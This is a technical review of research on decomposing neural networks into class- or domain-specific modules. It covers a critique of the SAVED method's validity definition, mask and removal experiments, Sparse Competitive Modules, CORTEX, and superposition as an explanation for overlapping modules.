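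Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressing a language model turns many right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right, so accuracy hardly changes. They call these changes flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of questions that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

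Identical accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike. But it occurred in only 8% of Singh's comparisons, so when Pan and Rajan's decomposition left accuracy exactly the same in 11 of 16 networks, that still suggests it changed few answers.

Flips also make small differences in accuracy hard to interpret. If a share p of n test inputs switch between right and wrong, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(p/n). With 5% switching on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, as large as many of the gains and losses in the decomposition studies.

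### The definition

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter the predicted class. Lee and colleagues consider all inputs within a distance τ of it. A decomposition is valid if it meets three conditions:

- Among inputs within τ of the boundary, the composed model and the original disagree on at most a share ε.
- No two modules have an overlap (Jaccard index) above γ.
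- Every module keeps at most 1 − η of the original's units, so it is smaller by at least η.

In symbols, with ŷ for the original's answer, ŷ′ for the composed model's and Sₖ for the units in module k, the conditions are

P(ŷ′(x) ≠ ŷ(x) | x is within τ of the boundary) ≤ ε,

|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ for every pair of modules, and

|Sₖ| / |S| ≤ 1 − η for every module, where S contains all the original's units.

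The limits on overlap and size rule out full copies of the network.

The first condition tests how closely the composed model matches the original, including its mistakes, so a composed model that corrected many of the original's errors near the boundary would fail. This makes sense for judging how well a network has been decomposed, but not for judging a replacement module, which is meant to change some answers.

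Lee and colleagues also prove that overall disagreement across all inputs is at most ε + δ, where δ is an upper bound on how often the models disagree on inputs farther than τ from the boundary. The proof adds the disagreements within τ of the boundary to those beyond it. The theorem is correct, but it assumes a value for δ, and nothing in the definition keeps δ small.

They justify the focus on the boundary by noting that predictions elsewhere tend to be stable. But those predictions are stable under small changes to the input, whereas decomposition changes the network. It might remove neurons that the network uses to recognise an image with great confidence. Counting disagreements on the remaining test inputs would show whether this happens, but they don't report that count.

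### Logit margins instead of distances

Computing the exact distance from an input to a large network's decision boundary is impractical, so Lee and colleagues use the logit margin, the largest logit minus the second largest. In the earlier example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the margin is 1.2. They rank the test inputs by margin and measure disagreement on the 20% with the smallest margins.

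*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, which is a gap between outputs, from the distance to the boundary, which is measured between inputs. The two can rank inputs differently. Suppose one image has a margin of 2 that shrinks by 10 for each unit of distance towards the boundary, and another has a margin of 1 that shrinks by 1 per unit. The first image has the larger margin but is 0.2 units from the boundary, while the second is 1 unit away.

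Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the two rankings in 32 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 in 30 of the classifiers. At 0.28, the rankings put about 64% of image pairs in the same order, and at 0.85, about 93%.

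These results may not carry over to networks trained in the ordinary way. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that distance to the boundary may mean little in fragile networks, where every input lies close to it. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues estimated distances throughout ordinary training on digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). After the first pass through the data, the boundary moved closer to the images on average, even while test errors were falling. In such a network, even a small τ could include most images, while the 20% rule always selects a fifth.

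The definition needs adapting for text because a sentence cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, although the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the network can. Lee and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.

The margin, meaning the gap between the top two logits, may suit these tests better than the distance to the decision boundary does. If removing part of the network changes no logit by more than d, it can change an answer only where the margin is at most 2d, however far the input is from the boundary. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits earlier work with a similar margin-based account of changed answers. But when a method removes half the network, d may be large, and answers with large margins can change too.

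Choosing inputs by margin instead of distance matters most for Lee and colleagues' second guarantee. They state that, with 95% confidence, the measured disagreement is within a small tolerance of the true disagreement near the boundary. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error from testing a finite random sample but not the error from choosing inputs by margin. The inequality also requires inputs that were not used to choose the masks, but their algorithm, as printed, uses one dataset both to choose the masks and to measure disagreement.

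### How SAVED builds modules

Lee and colleagues call their method SAVED (Semantic-Aware Verification-Driven Decomposition). Verification here means proving properties of a network, which they expect to take less computation for small modules. They present this as a finding in their introduction, but they report no verification experiment and list the question under future work.

SAVED starts with the full copies described earlier, each of which outputs its own class's logit and the largest of the others. It then creates inputs very close to the decision boundary. To do this, it changes a real input in small steps that push the network towards a different answer. The result may lie well past the boundary, so SAVED then searches between the original and changed inputs for a point closer to the boundary.

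Suppose the network classifies the original image as a 5 and the altered one as a 6. SAVED averages the two images pixel by pixel. The average then replaces whichever image the network put in the same class, so an average classified as a 5 replaces the original. Each round halves the distance between the two images, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The search comes from DeepDIG, which Karimi, Derr and Tang tested on three sets of images in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In DeepDIG, the search fails if the network assigns an average to a third class.

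SAVED then learns a mask for each copy from both the ordinary inputs and the ones near the boundary. The network's weights stay frozen. As in GradSplitter, gradient descent adjusts a stored number for each unit through the straight-through estimator. The loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty for keeping too many units, and the target is to remove half of them. The masks cover whole neurons or channels (the feature maps that kernels produce) because masks over single weights tended to overlap heavily.

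Lee and colleagues say this step encourages separation between modules, but the loss in their algorithm has no term for overlap, and SAVED learns each mask separately. Any separation must therefore come from the starting values, the training data or chance.

Learning the masks separately may also cause errors when the modules vote. If the cross-entropy compares a module's two scores in the usual way, it depends only on the difference between them, but the vote picks the class whose module has the highest first score. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, the cat module outputs 5 for cat and 2 for the best alternative, while the dog module outputs 4 for dog and 6 for the best alternative. The vote correctly picks cat. If masking had instead left the dog module with scores of 7 and 9, its loss would be the same, but the vote would pick dog, even though the dog module scores the alternative higher.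 Voting by the difference between the scores would avoid this and might reduce the disagreement in the experiments that failed.

### Results on text

For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-small, a small version of the language model BERT, on two tasks. In DBPedia-14, the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds, such as companies and artists. In AG News, it sorts news stories into four topics. The researchers set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3.

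| Measure | Limit | DBPedia-14 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, lowest-margin 20% | | 0.0521 | 0.2125 |
| Disagreement plus sampling allowance | at most 0.1 | 0.0636 | 0.2473 |
| Largest overlap between two modules | at most 0.5 | 0.3629 | 0.3950 |
| Share of units removed | at least 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Result | | pass | fail |

On AG News, the composed model changed more than a fifth of the low-margin answers, but comparing confusion matrices would understate this. A confusion matrix gives the share of inputs with each combination of true and predicted class. Each changed answer moves an input from one cell to another, so a disagreement of 0.2125 would produce a total difference of 0.425 between the two models' matrices if no changes cancelled out. The actual difference was 0.170, so about 60% of the movement cancelled out. Accuracy can hide even more, because it adds up only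 the cells for correct answers.

The test on DBPedia-14 was probably easier, because the difficulty of the lowest-margin 20% of inputs depends on the dataset. Models fine-tuned from BERT usually classify about 99% of DBPedia-14 texts correctly, so most of that 20% are probably still clear cases. AG News has more ambiguous texts. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a larger BERT model misclassified 5.66% of its texts. Using the same margin cut-off for both tasks, or reporting disagreement at several cut-offs, would make the results easier to compare.

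The modules also differed widely, which the pass does not show. Disagreement was 0.0165 for the best DBPedia-14 class, 0.0675 for the median class and 0.5072 for the worst. If these figures compare yes/no answers, as the description suggests, the worst module matches the original on its boundary inputs no more often than random guessing would. Lee and colleagues explain that other modules can make up for its errors when they vote, and that their definition applies only to the composed model.

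The definition accounts for changed answers, which composed accuracy misses, but like composed accuracy it evaluates the modules only as a group. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to reuse one module. A limit on each module's own disagreement would address it, and the worst DBPedia-14 module would fail any reasonable limit.

### Overlap close to chance

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of removing half of BERT-small on DBPedia-14. Wanda, a pruning method, scores weights by their size and by how active their inputs are. Mutual information pruning keeps the units whose activity is most informative about the labels. The last column, calculated from the overlap, gives the share of one module's units that also belong to the other.

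| Method | What it removes | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Units shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVED, equal starting values | whole units | 0.0521 | 0.3629 | 53 |
| SAVED, starting values based on weight size | whole units | 0.1272 | 0.9223 | 96 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 | 99.7 |
| Wanda | whole units | 0.3795 | 0.9885 | 99 |
| Mutual information | whole units | 0.3491 | 0.8668 | 93 |

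Wanda's first result best shows why overlap should be measured as well as agreement. Its 14 modules reproduce over 99% of the low-margin answers, but they all keep almost the same half of the network. This is a smaller version of the full-copy baseline, yet composed accuracy alone would make it look like an excellent decomposition. It may well be the best option in the table for a developer who only wants a smaller classifier.

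The overlap in the passing result is much lower, but two random halves of a network overlap by 0.333 on average. The reported 0.3629 is the largest overlap among 91 pairs of modules. If each mask were a random half of 4,000 units, the largest would be about 0.35. Like Pan and Rajan's accurate modules, these show no sign of overlapping less than they would by chance.

The limit of 0.5 excludes near-duplicate modules, as intended, but meeting it does not show that different classes use different parts of the network. Two modules that each keep half the network can share two thirds of their units and still meet the limit, so random halves would pass. Random modules would fail only if they kept more than two thirds of the network.

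Changing SAVED's starting values to favor units with large weights raised the largest overlap from 0.36 to 0.92, even though the network, the loss and the amount removed stayed the same. Lee and colleagues describe decomposability as a property of the trained network, not the procedure, but here whether the network passed depended on the procedure. One could reply that a network is decomposable if any procedure succeeds. In that case, a failure shows only that the procedures tried so far did not work, which weakens Lee and colleagues' conclusions about vision networks.

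SAVED's agreement with the original classifier is harder to explain by chance, since it changed 5% of the low-margin answers while the other methods that remove whole units changed over a third. Its choice of units clearly mattered, although it was also the only one of these methods to train its masks on boundary inputs. It is still unclear whether the units it kept belong to particular classes or whether many other selections of half the units would have worked as well for each class.

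Two studies of BERT make the second explanation plausible. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) grouped neurons that carry similar information, kept one at random from each group and trained new classifiers on the outputs of those neurons alone. It reports that leaving out 85% of BERT's neurons in this way did not reduce average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues learned masks over BERT's frozen weights for eleven language tasks, which performed comparably to ordinary fine-tuning. Masks for different tasks tended to differ, but so did masks for the same task when training started from different random values, and these same-task masks performed about equally well.

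A simple control would be to use SAVED to learn two masks for the same class from different random starting values. If they also overlapped by about 0.36, we could infer nothing about the classes from the low overlap between them. If they overlapped much more, that would be good evidence of class-specific parts.

A mask can also work without uncovering a module that training created, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, learned masks for networks with random, untrained weights. One masked network matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

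### Language and vision

Lee and colleagues also tested a ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, a vision Transformer, on CIFAR-10. Decomposition failed for both models in every configuration. Removing whole units gave low overlap but too much disagreement. Removing single weights could preserve the answers only when the modules overlapped almost completely. They conclude that language Transformers store class information in sparse, separate parts, while vision networks spread it over features that many classes share.

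The evidence for this contrast is thin. Vision networks were tested on only one dataset, and they failed. Language networks passed on DBPedia-14 but failed on AG News, so language alone does not explain the pass. DBPedia-14 has more classes than the other two datasets and is probably the easiest, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two text tasks differ in several ways. They could separate some of these explanations by retraining BERT-small on only four of the DBPedia-14 classes and by testing vision networks on an easy dataset such as handwritten digits.

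The vision results are also only ticks and crosses, without disagreement figures, so readers cannot tell whether DeiT-small narrowly missed the limit of 0.1 or changed half its answers. Lee and colleagues list Pan and Rajan's method for convolutional networks among their baselines but give no result for it.

Masks over whole neurons could also miss separation between combinations of neurons, as in the recurrent network mentioned earlier. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* reports a similar result for a network trained on eleven cognitive tasks, including responding opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The study removed parts of the network and scored how selectively each removal harmed one of these two tasks and spared the other. The score was 0.00 for groups of single neurons, 0.37 for combinations of neurons found by rotating the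 network's internal representation, and 0.47 for more flexible combinations. In vision models, similar combinations separated the content of a picture from its artistic style, although both used many of the same neurons. This shows that separate functions can share neurons, but it does not prove that ResNet-34 has class modules, because content and style are not classes.

GradSplitter offers another reason to doubt that vision networks face a general barrier. Its SimCNN modules lost only 0.87 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and unlike SAVED, it trains all the masks and heads together. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the boundary test would examine the 2,000 with the smallest margins and permit about 140 changed answers, including the sampling allowance. The accuracy loss means that at least 87 answers changed across the whole test set, and possibly many more, so GradSplitter could pass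 or fail. Running the test on its modules would show whether the failures in vision come from the networks or from SAVED.

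## Mask and removal experiments in machine learning

The per-class experiments described so far run a module's part of the network without the rest and measure how well it classifies, usually alongside other modules. Good results show that the parts are sufficient for the task, but not that a part is separate, meaning that the network can still recognize the other classes without it. To test separateness, researchers have to remove the part from the original network and measure accuracy on the other classes.

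The three-pixel network used earlier to explain Pan and Rajan's method shows how different these properties are. Its module for class A works with only neurons 1, 2 and 3. If we remove those three neurons from the original network, only neuron 4 remains, and images of B and C get a logit of zero for every class. The network then classifies only the bright image of A correctly.

In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan removed the gorilla module from a set of 202. But every other module had its own copy of the weights it needed, so the removal could not show whether the classes shared weights.

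### Keeping and removing the weights for one function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ran both tests on the same networks. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and learned a mask over individual weights using only examples of one function, such as addition. Each weight started with a 90% probability of being kept, and training adjusted these probabilities to reduce the error plus a penalty for keeping weights. The module consists of the weights whose probability ended above 50%. Running the module alone tests sufficiency, and inverting the mask, which removes the module and keeps everything else, tests separateness.

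In one task, the network adds or multiplies two numbers and outputs the last two digits of the result. An extra input specifies the operation, but the two operations share the number inputs and the outputs. In the other task, the network adds two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 1%.

| Network | Module's function | Module alone: own function | Module alone: other function | Module removed: own function | Module removed: other function |
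|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Addition | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Fully connected | Multiplication | 100 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | Addition | 100 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fully connected | Adding pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Fully connected | Adding pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 21 | 92 |
| LSTM | Adding pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Adding pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 99 |

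Every module performs its own function perfectly and fails at the other, so the sufficiency test gives the same result for both tasks, but the removal test gives different results. Removing the module for one pair's addition leaves the other pair's addition almost intact, whereas removing the multiplication module also ruins addition. Some of this damage may be due to the multiplication module's size, since it has 3.8 times as many weights as the addition module. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much.

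The results for the two pairs also mean that the network learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing one set of weights. The method can detect reuse, since the masks showed almost complete sharing when Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its hidden layers could not tell the pairs apart. They conclude that sharing depends more on whether two functions use the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are. All the classes in an image classifier use the same pixels, so their modules might overlap even if the classes had little in common.

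Csordás and colleagues also removed one pair's module from only the hidden layers, leaving all the input and output weights in place. Accuracy was then around 90% on both pairs, so other hidden weights could evidently do the removed module's job. This complicates the removal test, because a module can be sufficient for a function without being necessary for it.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied both tests to ResNet-50 and BERT-small, and controlled for what masks can do by themselves. In one task, the network sees four images and picks the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside another and touches it. They learned one mask for "inside" and one for "touching". If each rule has its own part of the network, each module should do better on its own rule, and the network without that module should do better on the other rule.

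This pattern generally appeared, but its strength varied. One network seemed to use a small, separate part to detect contact and more widely spread weights to count shapes. In three cases, masks learned on randomly initialised networks gave results that were not significantly different from those on trained networks, so these cases are not evidence that training created separate parts.

### Removing the weights for one class

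Csordás and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 is the closest to the per-class studies. They learned one mask using all ten classes and ten more that each left out one class. The mask learned without cats, for example, should drop the weights needed only to recognize cats. They kept the output layer's mask the same throughout, so the network could still output "cat".

Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. The networks often confused the missing class with classes that look similar. Without the weights for airplanes, for instance, the small network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, whose images also tend to have blue backgrounds.

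These results are compatible with the large overlaps between per-class modules. A class may depend on some weights that no other class needs and on many that other classes also use. The exclusive weights are probably not sufficient, because recognising a cat, for example, also requires general features such as edges. A module that can recognise the class has to include both kinds of weights, so it can overlap heavily with other modules even though some of its weights serve only that class.

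The experiment may overstate how exclusive the removed weights are to one class. A mask trained without cat images has a lower error if the network never answers "cat", so training may drop weights that detect cats even if other classes make some use of them. Removing the weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa, which fits this explanation.

Csordás and colleagues also checked whether their masks were reproducible. Two masks learned separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes overlapped by 93% on average. Comparing this figure with the overlap between masks for different pairs would show how much of the overlap is specific to the classes. Repeating the reproducibility check on Lee and colleagues' modules would help in interpreting the low overlap between them.

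### Importance and coherence

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, began with groups of neurons instead of functions. (The paper is also known as *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*.) They used a clustering algorithm to group neurons that had strong connections or whose activity rose and fell together. They then divided these groups by layer and scored each one in two ways:

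- **Importance** is how much the network's accuracy falls when they remove the group.
- **Coherence** is how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same thing. One measure looks at classes: after removing the group, it subtracts the smallest drop in accuracy for any class from the largest. Another measures how strongly a single artificial image can excite the whole group.

They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, a control that most of the per-class studies lack. The removal tests covered 20 combinations of network and clustering method. In all 20, highly important groups were more common than expected by chance, but the average group was more important than the random groups in only seven.

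Whether the groups were more coherent than random ones depended on the measure. They usually did better on the artificial images, which suggests that their neurons detect related visual features. On the class measure, they scored lower than random groups on average in all 20 combinations. This is partly because a group that does little damage overall cannot do much more damage to one class than to another. But that does not explain the result for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, where removing a group did more damage than removing random neurons and still affected the classes more evenly.

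The clusters in these networks therefore do not seem to correspond to classes. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 result, because Csordás and colleagues used class labels to search for individual weights. Two classes can use the same neuron but depend on different weights leading into it, and removing whole neurons would miss that separation.

### Sparse Competitive Modules

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026) trains a network with Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM), a method that forms separate modules without assigning classes to them in advance. In the main experiments, SCM divides a hidden layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest activation stays on, and the other three output zero.

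The training loss is

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 × (H_image − H_average).

The entropy H measures how evenly the activation is spread over the four modules. It is 0 if one module has all the activation and ln 4, or about 1.39, if all four have equal shares. H_image is the average entropy for single images, and H_average is the entropy after averaging the shares over a batch of images. The term in brackets reaches its minimum of −1.39 when each image's activation is all in one module and the batch uses all four modules equally. The term is 0 if the activation is all in the same module for every image, or if it is spread equally over the four modules for every image. The labels affect only the cross-entropy.

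On 100 ImageNet classes, SCM reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. Related classes used the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, so the modules tended to specialise in broad categories such as dogs or vehicles.

For the removal test, the study assigned each class to the module that its images used most often. It removed one module at a time and compared the accuracy loss on that module's classes with the loss on all other classes. For comparison, it divided an ordinary network's hidden layers into four modules and treated the most active module as the one in use. The table shows the average losses in percentage points.

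| Network | Hidden layer | Module's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| SCM | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

In the second layer, the difference is almost as large in the ordinary network, whose modules are arbitrary blocks of neurons. This is expected, because the test assigns each class to the block that its images activate most, and removing that block tends to do the most harm. The third layer provides better evidence of specialisation, although the results come from a single training run. Even there, the other classes lost 9 points, so the modules are only partly separate by class.

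### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (September 2026) describes a method for language models that pairs each module in advance with one domain of text, such as code, law or biomedicine. The method then learns which parts of the network belong to each module. It needs a domain label for every training example.

CORTEX divides the model's weights into groups, each associated with one attention head or 128 neurons. Every group has seven shares that add up to 1, one for each of six domains and one for a shared module. During training, CORTEX calculates separately how each domain's examples would change a group's weights. If the domains would change them in similar ways, the shared module's share grows. If one domain would make large changes that differ from the others', that domain's share grows. The shares then determine how much each domain's examples can change the group. After training, the model runs normally,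 with all its weights active.

To remove a module, the researchers subtract its portion of every group from the model. They then measure how much the loss rises. Loss is higher when the model gives the correct text a lower probability. The control is a model trained the same way but with fixed, random portions.

| Model | Portions | Rise in loss, own domain | Average rise, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
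| 160 million parameters | Learned | 0.1901 | 0.0064 |
| 160 million parameters | Random | 0.0097 | 0.0086 |
| Qwen3-8B | Learned | 0.1557 | 0.0106 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.0374 | 0.0108 |
| Qwen3-32B | Learned | 0.1657 | 0.0059 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.0298 | 0.0097 |

In Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, removing a module reduces the typical probability of a correct token (a word or part of a word) by about 14% in the module's own domain and 1% in the others. This is much stronger evidence than SCM's that the modules are separate. A second control supports it. When the researchers shuffled the learned portions among the groups within each weight matrix and removed the same total amount of weight, the gap between the effects on a module's own domain and on the others shrank from 0.145 to 0.043.

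However, the modules are probably not sufficient for their domains. Removing one raises the loss in its domain by about a tenth, so most of the model's ability there must come from elsewhere, including the shared module. In the smallest model, leaving out the shared module raised the loss from 0.073 to 0.122 and made the other modules less selective in all six domains. A shared place for common knowledge apparently helps the other modules specialise. The paper argues that the per-class training losses in MwT and MODA, which penalise similarity between classes, can discourage useful sharing.

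### Superposition

Per-class modules may overlap because classes need the same features, or because the choice among interchangeable units was arbitrary. They may also overlap because of superposition, in which a network represents each feature as a pattern of activity across neurons that other features also use. This lets the network represent more features than it has neurons.

For example, two neurons whose outputs can be positive or negative can represent three features:

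- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two outputs by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only B is present, the sums are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, so only B's detector fires. If A and B are present, each of their detectors outputs 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and no detector fires. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

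No mask over these neurons can remove B alone. Masking the first neuron removes A and keeps B and C. Masking the second keeps A but makes B and C indistinguishable. But subtracting the part of any activity that lies along B's pattern removes B and leaves A and C at three quarters of their strength.

This suggests testing image classifiers by comparing the effects of removing neurons and removing patterns of activity. If removing a pattern harms only one class, and removing a group of neurons never has the same effect, superposition is a likely cause of the overlap. In the recurrent networks mentioned earlier, combinations of neurons separated functions that single neurons did not, which is evidence of this kind, but not for image classes. Superposition could also have contributed to vision models failing Lee and colleagues' boundary test.

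Superposition should decrease when a network has more neurons, so network size provides another test. Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small to fit their task well tend to share more weights between functions. In another experiment, they trained one network on a series of digit tasks and froze the weights each task used. Later tasks reused few of the frozen weights until the free ones ran out. Both results fit the idea that limited capacity causes sharing. But if a function needs a fixed number of weights, it uses a smaller fraction of a larger network, which also lowers the overlap expected by chance. A fair test would measure whether overlap falls faster than this chance level as networks grow.

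It would also help to know which classes overlap. If modules overlap because classes share features, the modules for cats and dogs should overlap more than those for cats and trucks. Superposition could produce large overlaps between unrelated classes, particularly if they seldom appear in the same picture. In that case, images containing both objects would cause more errors for unrelated pairs with high overlap than for other unrelated pairs.
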